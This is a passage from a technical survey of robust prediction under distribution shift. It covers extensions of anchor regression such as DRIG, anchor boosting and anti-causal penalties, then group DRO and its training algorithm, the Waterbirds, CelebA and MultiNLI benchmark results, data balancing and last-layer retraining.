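Finally, the first step of the proof solves a linear system, and because the system is linear, doubling a shift doubles the change in the residual. With a nonlinear model, nothing observed at moderate doses determines the error at doses outside the training range. Rothenhäusler and colleagues define a nonlinear version of the estimator and conjecture that it behaves similarly, but they don't describe the set of shifts it would cover. Londschien and colleagues report that the guarantee extends to models that are linear in a nonlinear embedding of the data. For anchor boosting, their own tree-based version, they report only a preliminary result for $\gamma=\infty$.

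## Anchor methods beyond linear models and mean shifts

The anchor penalty depends only on the mean residual of each environment. Suppose doctors in one hospital follow a fixed dosing rule, while doctors in a second hospital deviate from it, up or down, for reasons unrelated to the patient, and the average dose is the same in both. The dose distributions differ, but every linear predictor has the same mean residual in the two hospitals, so anchor regression returns OLS for any value of $\gamma$. Some later methods use such differences in variance, and others drop the requirement of a linear model, a continuous outcome or an exactly measured anchor, but these methods differ in how much of the original guarantee they keep.

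### Shifts in variance: DRIG

Shen and colleagues propose *distributional robustness via invariant gradients* (DRIG), which compares the environments' risks instead of their mean residuals. Let $R_e(b)$ be the mean squared error in environment $e$, and let $\omega_e$ be weights that sum to 1, equal by default. DRIG minimises

$$\mathcal L_\gamma(b)=\min_{e}R_e(b)+\gamma\sum_{e}\omega_e\Big(R_e(b)-\min_{e'}R_{e'}(b)\Big).$$

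The first term is the lowest risk among the training environments. The second is $\gamma$ times the average amount by which the environments' risks exceed it. At $\gamma=1$ the objective is the ordinary pooled risk.

The model is $Z=\mathbf BZ+\varepsilon^e$ with $Z=(X,Y)$. Hidden confounders are no longer separate variables, but they make the components of $\varepsilon^e$ dependent. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ may differ between environments in mean, variance or both. Let $S_e=\mathbb E[\varepsilon^e\varepsilon^{e\top}]$. The main assumption is that one training environment, the *reference environment* 0, satisfies $S_0\preceq S_e$ for every $e$. The reference environment is therefore the least disturbed, in that every linear combination of the noise components has its smallest second moment there.

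As in the proof of Theorem 1, the residual is a linear combination $w_b^\top\varepsilon^e$, so $R_e(b)=w_b^\top S_e w_b$. The reference environment therefore has the lowest risk for every $b$, and the objective becomes

$$\mathcal L_\gamma(b)=w_b^\top\Big(S_0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e(S_e-S_0)\Big)w_b.$$

This is the largest risk over all test environments whose noise $v$ satisfies $\mathbb E[vv^\top]\preceq S_0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e(S_e-S_0)$. Minimising it gives the best linear predictor for the worst environment in that set.

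In the example with irregular dosing, let $m$ be the mean square of the arbitrary part of the dose, with $m=0$ in the first hospital and $m=2$ in the second. The rest of the dosing model is unchanged, so the risk is $(1-b)^2(m+1)+(3-b)^2+1$. The average of $m$ is 1, so the DRIG objective is $(1-b)^2(\gamma+1)+(3-b)^2+1$, the same function that anchor regression minimised when the hospitals differed in their means. At $\gamma=5$, DRIG has the same worst-case risk as before, 4.43, this time over $m\le5$. Anchor regression still gives the OLS fit, which has a risk of 5.44 at $m=5$. The set $m\le5$ also contains a constant shift of $\sqrt5$, although the training hospitals had the same mean dose.

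The reference assumption holds exactly when every linear combination of the covariates and the outcome has its smallest mean square in environment 0, so it can be checked against the recorded data. It fails if one hospital has more variable dosing and the other has patients of more variable severity, because then neither is less disturbed in every direction. Which hospital has the lowest risk then depends on $b$, and the objective may no longer be convex. Shen and colleagues also prove versions of their results under a weaker assumption, in which a group of mildly disturbed environments replaces the single reference.

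Anchor regression is the case where environments differ only by constant shifts $\mathbf Ma_e$ and the reference has $a_0=0$. Then $S_e-S_0=\mathbf Ma_ea_e^\top\mathbf M^\top$, and the two objectives coincide. The original dosing model violates the condition $a_0=0$ because its hospitals have shifts of $+1$ and $-1$. Their second moments are equal, so every $b$ has the same risk in both, and DRIG returns OLS at any $\gamma$. One remedy is to measure all variables from one hospital's means, which makes the shifts 0 and 2. The protected set is then centred on that hospital instead of the midpoint between the two, so the user has to decide which environment counts as undisturbed.

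When the shifts are additive and the reference is unshifted, DRIG's set contains the anchor regression set with the same $\gamma$. With two environments, anchor regression covers shifts in at most two dimensions, however many covariates there are. DRIG can cover every direction if $S_1-S_0$ is positive definite, which requires the second environment to add variation to all the variables. The interventions also need not be additive and may, for instance, multiply the noise.

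The name of the method refers to its behaviour for large $\gamma$. The solution approaches a vector that satisfies *gradient invariance*,

$$\sum_e\omega_e\nabla R_e(b)=\nabla R_0(b).$$

With squared loss the gradient is $-2\,\mathbb E_e[X(Y-X^\top b)]$, so the condition restricts the association between the covariates and the residual. This association may be non-zero, as long as its average over the environments equals its value in the reference. In the dosing model, the causal coefficient $b=1$ leaves the residual $2H+\varepsilon_Y$, whose covariance with the dose is 2 in both hospitals because irregular dosing is unrelated to severity. The causal coefficient therefore satisfies gradient invariance despite the hidden confounder.

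In general, the limit is the vector with the lowest reference risk among those that satisfy the condition. It equals the causal coefficients if the interventions act on all covariates but not on the outcome or the hidden variables. Two environments can be enough for this when variances shift, even with many covariates.

### Boosted trees, random forests and learned representations

Clinical predictors often use *gradient boosting*, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that remain. Londschien and colleagues combine it with the anchor penalty. For predictions $f=(f_1,\dots,f_n)$ and the anchor projection $\Pi$ of the previous section, their *anchor boosting* loss is

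$$\ell(f,y)=\tfrac12\|y-f\|^2+\tfrac12(\gamma-1)\|\Pi(y-f)\|^2,$$

with gradient $g=-(y-f)-(\gamma-1)\Pi(y-f)$ and Hessian $\mathbf H=I+(\gamma-1)\Pi$. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from the mean outcome as the prediction for everyone.
2. Fit a decision tree to the negative gradient. When the anchor is a hospital label, the target for patient $i$ in hospital $e$ is $r_i+(\gamma-1)\bar r_e$, the patient's own residual plus a multiple of the hospital's mean residual.
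3. Keep the tree's splits but recompute its leaf values. If $\mathbf L$ is the matrix that records which patient falls into which leaf, the new values are $-(\mathbf L^\top\mathbf H\mathbf L)^{-1}\mathbf L^\top g$.
4. Add the tree to the model, multiplied by a learning rate such as 0.1, and return to step 2.

Because the loss is quadratic, step 3 finds the best leaf values for the given splits. Ordinary boosting with squared loss can set each leaf to the average residual inside it, but here the leaves interact because patients from one hospital fall into several of them. Suppose one leaf holds exactly the patients of one hospital, each with a residual of 1. The average target in that leaf is $\gamma$, but the value that minimises the loss is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $\gamma$ above 20, repeated steps without the correction in step 3 overshoot further each time. An earlier boosting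 proposal by Bühlmann had no such correction, and Londschien and colleagues report that it appears crucial at larger $\gamma$, especially for classification. Their implementation trains 1,000 trees on a million observations in about a minute or less on a 32-core machine.

Anchor boosting has no worst-case guarantee at any finite $\gamma$, so the case for it rests on an analogy with linear models. Trees predict a constant beyond the training range, so an extreme covariate cannot produce an extreme prediction. This limits some failures, but if the outcome keeps rising with the dose, for example, a tree trained on doses up to 4 makes the same prediction at 40 as at 4, and its error grows as the dose rises further above 4.

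Londschien and colleagues also describe a random-forest version by Ulmer and Scheidegger (2025). This version linearly rescales the data and chooses every split to minimise the anchor loss directly, whereas anchor boosting chooses splits by how well they fit the gradient. Its computing time grows considerably faster than the sample size, so it is too slow for intensive care data with ten million observations.

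In *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025) prove a guarantee against shifts of bounded size, which they believe is the first of its kind for nonlinear causal models. They use *identifiable representation learning*, which aims to recover the hidden variables behind the observed covariates up to simple ambiguities such as a change of scale. The weak point is probably the representation, since a bound on shifts in the recovered variables is of little use if the recovery is poor.

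### Binary, censored and ordinal outcomes

For a binary outcome, or a survival time cut off by the end of a study, the residual $Y-X^\top b$ is not the natural measure of error. Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021), in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, replace it with the *score residual*. To compute it, add an artificial intercept $\alpha$ to the fitted model, differentiate the log-likelihood of one observation with respect to $\alpha$, and set $\alpha=0$. The result measures how strongly that observation would pull the prediction up or down. The training loss is

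$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log L_i+\frac{\xi}{n}\,\|\Pi r\|^2,$$

where $L_i$ is the likelihood of observation $i$, $r$ is the vector of score residuals and $\xi\ge0$ sets the strength of the penalty. For normal linear regression with constant variance, the score residual is the ordinary residual divided by the standard deviation, and the loss is equivalent to anchor regression with $\xi=(\gamma-1)/2$.

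In a survival model with proportional hazards, the score residual is the number of observed events (0 or 1) minus the cumulative hazard predicted up to the patient's last observation. A patient who dies when the predicted cumulative hazard is 0.3 has a residual of 0.7, and one who leaves the study alive at that point has a residual of $-0.3$. If the residuals in one hospital are mostly positive, the model predicts too few deaths there, and the penalty grows.

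Londschien and colleagues use the same idea for classification. With labels $y_i=\pm1$ and a *probit* model, in which the probability of a positive outcome is $\Phi(f_i)$ for the standard normal distribution function $\Phi$ with density $\varphi$, their loss is

$$-\sum_i\log\Phi(y_if_i)+\tfrac12(\gamma-1)\|\Pi r\|^2,\qquad r_i=\frac{y_i\,\varphi(f_i)}{\Phi(y_if_i)}.$$

At $f_i=1$ the model gives a probability of 84%. The residual is then 0.29 if the event happens and $-1.53$ if it does not, and it averages to zero when the probability is correct. The method uses probit rather than the more common logistic model because this loss is convex with probit but not with logistic, and the leaf updates need convexity to be stable.

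The guarantee is much weaker here. As $\xi\to\infty$, the score residuals become uncorrelated with the anchor. Kook and colleagues prove that the mean of these residuals then stays constant under any intervention on the anchor, if that mean is a linear function of the anchor. When the anchor is an environment label, linearity holds automatically for the environments in the training data, but it remains an assumption for a new environment, such as a new hospital. The rest of the residual distribution can still change, and the result gives no bound on the worst-case loss at a finite $\xi$. The limit also does not recover the causal coefficients, even if the anchor is a valid instrument.

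Kook and colleagues test the method on housing prices in 506 census tracts around Boston, using town as the anchor and holding out each town in turn. Three areas, Beacon Hill, Back Bay and the North End, were consistently the hardest to predict. Up to a certain strength, the penalty improved predictions in these areas, but it worsened predictions in most other towns. For the normal linear model, mild penalties of $\xi=1$ and $\xi=10$ notably improved worst-case performance with little loss of accuracy in the other towns. The theory describes this trade-off for squared loss, but no theorem guarantees it for the skewed and censored models in the same experiment.

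### Anchors observed with noise

*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* gives the exact form of the smaller protected set that remains when a noisy proxy $W$ takes the place of the anchor $A$. If $\nu$ is the value that replaces the anchor in a new environment, anchor regression on $W$ protects against

$$\mathbb E[\nu\nu^\top]\preceq\mathbb E[AA^\top]+(\gamma-1)\,\Omega_W,\qquad \Omega_W=\mathbb E[AW^\top]\,\mathbb E[WW^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb E[WA^\top].$$

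With one anchor of variance 1, $\Omega_W$ is the *reliability ratio*, the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the anchor. Anyone who knew this ratio could raise $\gamma$ to compensate. But the data on $X$, $Y$ and $W$ do not in general determine the ratio, and the paper gives an example where they do not determine the best robust predictor either.

Using several anchors creates a further problem. A larger $\gamma$ strengthens the penalty in all directions, but noise in the proxies may affect some directions more than others. In one simulation, the first anchor acts on causes of the outcome and the second on its effects, and the proxies measure the second anchor much less precisely. The effects then look more stable than they are, so the regression gives them too much weight.

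Two proxies with independent errors solve both problems. For a single anchor with $W=A+\varepsilon_W$ and $Z=A+\varepsilon_Z$, the penalty with one proxy is $\mathbb E[r_bW]^2/\mathbb E[W^2]$. The numerator is correct, since the measurement error is unrelated to the residual, but the error inflates the denominator. The paper replaces the penalty with

$$\frac{\mathbb E[r_bW]\;\mathbb E[Zr_b]}{\mathbb E[ZW]}=\frac{\mathbb E[r_bA]^2}{\mathbb E[A^2]},$$

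which is exactly the penalty for the unobserved anchor. In the dosing model with error variances of 1, $\mathbb E[W^2]$ is 2 but $\mathbb E[ZW]$ is 1, the variance of the anchor itself. The matrix version restores the full guarantee if each proxy has as many components as the anchor and reflects every direction in which the anchor varies. If the two measurements share an error, for example because one laboratory calibrated both instruments, the denominator is wrong again.

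The same paper lets the user aim at an expected shift. Let $c_b$ be the coefficients from regressing the residual on the anchor, $\Sigma_A$ the anchor's training covariance, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ the mean and covariance expected for the anchor in the new environment. *Targeted anchor regression* minimises

$$\mathbb E[r_b^2]+c_b^\top(\Sigma-\Sigma_A)c_b+(c_b^\top\mu-\alpha)^2$$

over $b$ and an intercept $\alpha$. This gives the lowest expected error under the anticipated shift, and also the lowest worst-case error over an ellipsoid centred at $\mu$.

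The paper tests these methods on hourly air pollution in five Chinese cities, with temperature as the proxy and one season held out at a time. Cross-validation on the remaining seasons chose no penalty in 11 of the 20 cases and the largest available penalty in the other nine. In those nine, the mean squared error averaged 0.537 for OLS, 0.531 with the anchor penalty and 0.525 with targeting. The targeted version was also given the mean and variance of temperature in the held-out season. The gains are small, and the all-or-nothing choice of penalty suggests that how far the held-out season will differ is hard to predict from the other three.

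### Outcomes that cause the covariates

In many measurement problems the outcome is the cause. The amount of blood the heart pumps per beat (the stroke volume) shapes the pressure wave in an artery, and a model has to infer the volume from the wave. Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-causal domain generalization*, study this setting with the model

$$Y=g(U,\varepsilon_Y),\qquad X=f(Y,U,\varepsilon_X)+\delta^e,$$

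where $U$ is hidden and the disturbance $\delta^e$ is independent of everything else. The functions $f$ and $g$ may be nonlinear. The environment changes the covariates and leaves the outcome alone.

For a linear predictor, the residual is $(Y-b^\top f)-b^\top\delta^e$. Since $Y$ and $f$ have mean zero in this model, the two parts are uncorrelated and the risk is

$$R_e(b)=\mathbb E[(Y-b^\top f)^2]+b^\top\,\mathbb E[\delta^e\delta^{e\top}]\,b.$$

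Only the last term varies between environments, and it does not involve $Y$. The covariates alone are therefore enough to estimate the directions of shift, and a hospital that recorded no outcomes can still contribute. The estimator minimises $\mathbb E_{\mathrm{tr}}[(Y-b^\top X)^2]+\gamma\,b^\top Qb$, where $\mathbb E_{\mathrm{tr}}$ averages over the labelled environments, and has the closed form

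$$b^\gamma=\big(\mathbb E_{\mathrm{tr}}[XX^\top]+\gamma Q\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb E_{\mathrm{tr}}[XY].$$

For shifts in the mean, $Q$ is the covariance matrix of the environments' covariate means. For shifts in the variance, $Q=\frac1p\sum_e(G_e-\bar G)^2$, where $p$ is the number of environments, $G_e$ is the covariance matrix of the covariates in environment $e$, and $\bar G$ is the average of the $G_e$. In both cases the solution minimises the worst-case risk over environments in which the second moment of $\delta$ exceeds its average in the labelled environments by at most $\gamma Q$.

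Suppose two monitors measure a quantity $Y$ of variance 1. The first has a noise variance of 0.5, but its calibration is one unit too high in half the hospitals and one unit too low in the rest. The second has a noise variance of 1 and the same calibration everywhere. OLS gives them weights of 0.25 and 0.375. With the mean penalty at $\gamma=4$, the weights are 0.08 and 0.46, and as $\gamma\to\infty$ they approach 0 and 0.5. If both calibrations varied independently, both weights would approach zero in this limit.

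When every environment has labels and equal weight and the variables are centred, the mean penalty coincides with anchor regression at parameter $\gamma+1$, because the mean residual of an environment is minus the shift in its mean prediction. The advantage of the mean penalty is that it can also use environments without labels. The covariance penalty is harder to interpret. Its matrix contains squared covariances, so multiplying all covariates by 10 makes the penalty 100 times as strong for the same predictions, and $\gamma$ no longer gives the size of a shift relative to training.

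Saengkyongam and colleagues reject the seemingly simpler approach of penalising differences in the variance of the predictions, because changes can cancel. If two uncorrelated covariates have variances of 2 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 2 in the other, their sum has a variance of 3 in both, even though it is sensitive to a change in either variance. Squaring the matrix differences before averaging prevents this cancellation.

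The penalty can do harm if the environment affects the outcome. In a hospital with sicker patients, the covariates differ because the outcome differs, and the mean penalty then discourages the model from using the directions that carry information about the outcome. Saengkyongam and colleagues faced this problem when predicting stroke volume, because patients have different baselines. They subtracted each patient's averages and predicted only the variation around them. This removes all mean shifts, so the anchor penalty is zero and only the covariance penalty can help.

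When each of 128 patients was held out in turn, the covariance penalty gave lower errors than ridge regression and group DRO, most clearly when few patients had labels. The median rank correlation between predicted and true variation stayed near 0.8, about the same as for ridge regression, so the improvement did not come merely from shrinking predictions towards zero. A $\gamma$ tuned on the test patients did much better than one chosen without them. In a second experiment, on an optical device with six light sensors, the researchers shifted the brightness of one colour and predicted the brightness of another. The mean penalty matched or beat ridge regression, anchor regression and group DRO, again with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

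The table compares the methods by the shifts they address and by what their theorems establish.

| Method | Shifts addressed | Status of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression | Mean shifts along the anchor's directions | Exact for linear models |
| DRIG | Changes in the mean or variance of the noise | Exact for linear models with a reference environment |
| Anchor boosting | Intended for the same shifts as anchor regression | None at finite $\gamma$ |
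| Representation learning (Sola and colleagues) | Bounded shifts in a nonlinear causal model | Theorem that relies on an identifiable representation |
| Distributional anchor regression | Interventions on the anchor, for binary, censored or ordinal outcomes | Constant mean score residual as $\xi\to\infty$; no worst-case bound |
| One noisy proxy | Mean shifts, over a smaller set | Exact for linear models, but the data do not reveal the set's size |
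| Two noisy proxies | Same set as with the anchor observed | Exact for linear models if the proxy errors are independent |
| Anti-causal mean penalty | Shifts in covariate means | Exact for linear predictors if the environment does not affect the outcome |
| Anti-causal covariance penalty | Shifts in covariate variances and covariances | As for the mean penalty, but the meaning of $\gamma$ depends on the units |

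## Group DRO: objective, training and regularisation

Anchor regression and its extensions extrapolate from the differences between training environments to larger differences elsewhere. Group DRO protects only against changes in how common each training group is, but it needs no causal model and works with any loss function, so it can train a neural network. Earlier researchers had proposed it for changes in class frequencies and in data sources. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when the network is large enough to fit its training data perfectly, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Researchers still widely use their algorithm and benchmarks.

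### Mixtures of the training groups

Suppose the training data come from $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, and let $R_g(\theta)$ be the risk in group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. A group can be an environment, such as a hospital, or a smaller part of the data, such as the patients in one hospital who develop kidney injury. The uncertainty set of all mixtures is then

$$\mathcal Q=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^m q_gP_g:\ q_g\ge0,\ \sum_g q_g=1\Big\}.$$

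With risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in three groups, an equal mixture has a risk of 0.53, and the third group alone has 0.9. No mixture can do worse, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. A single group is therefore always a worst case, and the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ R_g(\theta).$$

The highest group risk is an upper bound on the risk even in a population made up almost entirely of a group that was rare in training, as long as the distribution within each group stays the same. *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, by Jeong, Kahng and Kim, points out that the uncertainty set excludes every shift beyond the convex hull of the groups. In the dosing model, for example, every coefficient has the same risk in both training hospitals, so group DRO with hospitals as groups returns the OLS fit, whose risk rises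 steeply at larger shifts.

How the groups are defined determines which shifts the uncertainty set covers. Sagawa and colleagues define a group as a combination of a class label and an attribute that tends to accompany it. In their bird photographs, the label is waterbird or landbird and the attribute is the background, land or water. Only 1.6% of the training images with a land background show a waterbird, but the uncertainty set includes mixtures in which this share is 50% or 100%. Group DRO therefore protects against a change in the relation between background and label. It would not protect against this change if the groups were the two backgrounds, because mixing those leaves the share of waterbirds on each background unchanged. Neither definition covers a shift to photographs of waterbirds in city streets.

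### The training algorithm

The maximum over groups equals the maximum of $\sum_gq_gR_g(\theta)$ over the weights $q$. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues therefore updates the weights and the model in turn. It starts with equal weights $q_g=1/m$ and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a group $g$, with equal probability for each, and then an example $(x,y)$ from that group.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on this example and multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
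3. Divide all weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the parameters by a gradient step that includes the group's new weight, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;(x,y))$.

Suppose there are four groups, each with a weight of 0.25, and $\eta_q=0.1$. The algorithm draws an image of a waterbird on land, and the loss is 2. The group's weight rises to $0.25\,e^{0.2}=0.305$. Dividing by the new sum of 1.055 gives this group a weight of 0.289 and the other three 0.237 each. The algorithm then multiplies the gradient for this image by 0.289. If, starting from equal weights, it draws each group ten times, and the loss stays at 2 for this group and 0.2 for the others, this group's weight grows to 0.67 and the others fall to 0.11 each. As the model improves on waterbirds on land, their loss falls and the weight stops growing. However, if the outcomes in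 one group are inherently noisier, its loss can stay the highest whatever the model learns, which the next section covers.

Because the algorithm draws all groups equally often, the average parameter step follows the gradient of the weighted risk $\sum_gq_gR_g(\theta)$. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which selected the group with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their algorithm updates the group weights gradually and takes less than 5% more time than ordinary stochastic gradient descent for the same number of passes through the data.

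For convex losses they also prove convergence. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the worst-group risk of the average parameter vector over $T$ steps, minus the lowest worst-group risk attainable. Then

$$\mathbb E[\varepsilon_T]\le 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}},$$

where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper bounds on the size of the parameters, the gradient and the loss. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps, and the bound grows slightly faster than the number of groups. It applies to the distributions from which the algorithm draws its examples. In practice the algorithm reuses a fixed training set, so the theorem limits the worst-group *training* loss, and the loss on new examples can be much higher. The theorem also does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the parameters.

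Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, consider data spread over several machines, or workers, for example at hospitals that keep their records in-house. Earlier methods for this setting optimise a modified objective, and their guarantees apply to the average of the workers' models, which no worker has. Bai and colleagues optimise the original objective and prove guarantees for each worker's model.

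### Group DRO as reweighted ERM

A simpler approach would be to give each group a fixed weight and minimise the weighted average loss. In the convex case, some choice of weights does lead to the group DRO solution. For any functions, the maximum over $q$ of the minimum over $\theta$ is at most the minimum over $\theta$ of the maximum over $q$. If the losses are continuous and convex and the set of allowed parameters is convex and compact, the two are equal. Let $q^*$ attain the first and $\theta^*$ the second. Then

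$$\min_\theta\sum_gq^*_gR_g(\theta)\ \le\ \sum_gq^*_gR_g(\theta^*)\ \le\ \max_q\sum_gq_gR_g(\theta^*).$$

The two ends are equal, so all three terms are equal, and $\theta^*$ minimises the risk with weights $q^*$.

These weights need not be equal. Suppose a model predicts the same number for every patient in three hospitals of equal size. The outcomes have averages of 0, 0 and 2, and a variance of 1 in each hospital. ERM, which weights these hospitals equally, predicts $2/3$, with a squared error of 2.78 in the third hospital. Group DRO predicts 1, with an error of 2 in all three. Weights of $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac12$ give the same prediction as group DRO. In general, finding the right weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

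With non-convex losses, there may be no weights for which reweighted ERM selects the model with the lowest worst-case loss. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points, which can be simplified to a choice between three models. The first has a loss of 0 on one point and 1 on the other, the second has the reverse, and the third has a loss of 0.6 on both. The third has the lowest worst-case loss. But for any weights that add up to 1, one of the first two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so reweighted ERM never selects the third.

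### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which an attribute predicts the label for most training examples but not for all.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Land or water background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Male or female | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
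| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation word such as "never" | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation |

The researchers made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. A model that looked only at the background would therefore be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Because average accuracy can be high despite these errors, the main score is *worst-group accuracy*, the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

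The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, on the two image datasets, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group test accuracies in per cent. The last row comes from a wider search over settings.

| Training | Waterbirds: ERM / group DRO | CelebA: ERM / group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM / group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
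| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |
| Best settings found | 63.7 / 91.4 | 47.8 / 88.9 | 66.4 / 77.7 |

With the best settings, group DRO's average accuracy was 3.5 points lower than ERM's on Waterbirds, 2.0 points lower on CelebA and 1.4 points lower on MultiNLI.

The test images belong to the same groups as the training images, so worst-group accuracy estimates performance in the worst training group, not in a new environment. A later section covers group DRO on domains not seen in training.

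### Why standard training fails and regularisation helps

At standard regularisation, both methods fitted the training data almost perfectly. ERM reached at least 99.9% training accuracy even in the worst group of each dataset. When the loss is close to zero on every example, the average loss and the highest group loss are both close to zero, so ERM and group DRO have nearly the same solutions. A large network can do well on either objective by memorising the small groups, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, without learning to recognise new examples from them.

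Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does no better than ERM in this regime. That is true on CelebA and nearly true on MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 60.0% to 76.9%. A possible reason for this gain is that many networks fit the training data perfectly, and until the losses vanish, the group weights can influence which one training reaches.

To prevent a perfect fit, the researchers raised the coefficient of the $\ell_2$ penalty, which keeps the network's parameters small, from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Fitting some groups better then means fitting others worse. On Waterbirds, ERM kept average accuracy high but misclassified many of the rarest cases, so its worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The stronger penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so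 much of this advantage carried over to the test set. Stronger regularisation alone therefore lowered worst-group accuracy, and group DRO alone had little or no effect on two of the datasets, but using both improved worst-group accuracy.

Early stopping after a single pass through the image data had a similar effect. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of ERM fell from 41.1% to 25.0%, while that of group DRO rose from 41.1% to 88.3%. Jeong and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) repeated the experiment with strong $\ell_2$ regularisation and averaged five runs. They obtained worst-group accuracies of 39.2% for ERM and 85.7% for group DRO on CelebA, and 23.5% and 84.1% on Waterbirds, close to the figures from 2019.

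Small groups can still overfit more than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term that depends on the group's size $n_g$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\Big\{\hat R_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat R_g$ is the training loss in group $g$ and $C$ is a tuning parameter. At $C=2$, the added term is 0.267 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.034 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the smallest group counts as worse than the largest until its training loss is 0.233 lower. In ERM the same terms would only add a constant to the objective, which would not affect training. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, although average accuracy on Waterbirds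 fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At $C=4$ the adjustment was too strong, and the larger groups did worse. The formula is a heuristic based on how generalisation bounds usually depend on sample size, so the adjusted loss is not a proven upper bound on the test loss.

### Simple group balancing

Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with ERM that samples every group equally often. The resampled ERM reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, somewhat below group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary ERM and 77.7% for group DRO.

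Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, examined balancing more thoroughly. They tried 50 random combinations of settings per method and dataset, repeated each five times, and selected the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. They added CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, where the attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic or religious identity. *Reweighting* means drawing all groups (or classes) equally often, and *subsampling* means discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest.

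| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class reweighting | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

ERM does far better here than in 2019, reaching 79.7% on CelebA instead of 47.8%, probably because the search was wider and also covered learning rates and batch sizes. Much of group DRO's advantage over ERM in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from the choice of settings.

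On Waterbirds, subsampling uses only 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet its worst-group accuracy matches that of group DRO within the margin of error. A pass through the data took 5 minutes on average with subsampling and 39 with group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues ask whether these benchmarks are too easy or whether the other methods fail to make good use of the data that subsampling discards.

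MultiNLI is the exception, with group DRO 8.4 points ahead of the next best method. Only about 7% of its training pairs contain a negation word, so the misleading pattern affects little of the data. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation, because it loses much of the information in the larger groups. Group DRO raises a group's weight only while its loss is high.

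Reweighting and subsampling also respond differently to regularisation. With weak regularisation, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for group subsampling. Logistic regression gives some insight into this difference. If a straight line can separate the two classes, unregularised training converges to the line with the widest margin. This line depends only on the examples closest to it, so any positive weights lead to the same line. Subsampling can move the line by removing some of these examples.

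### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ERM often learns the right features but gives them too little weight. They trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM, and its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, so it had learned to recognise the birds. The same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94% even for a network trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water.

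Their method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), keeps the trained network but replaces its last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a small dataset with equal-sized groups. They took this dataset from the validation data, repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results.

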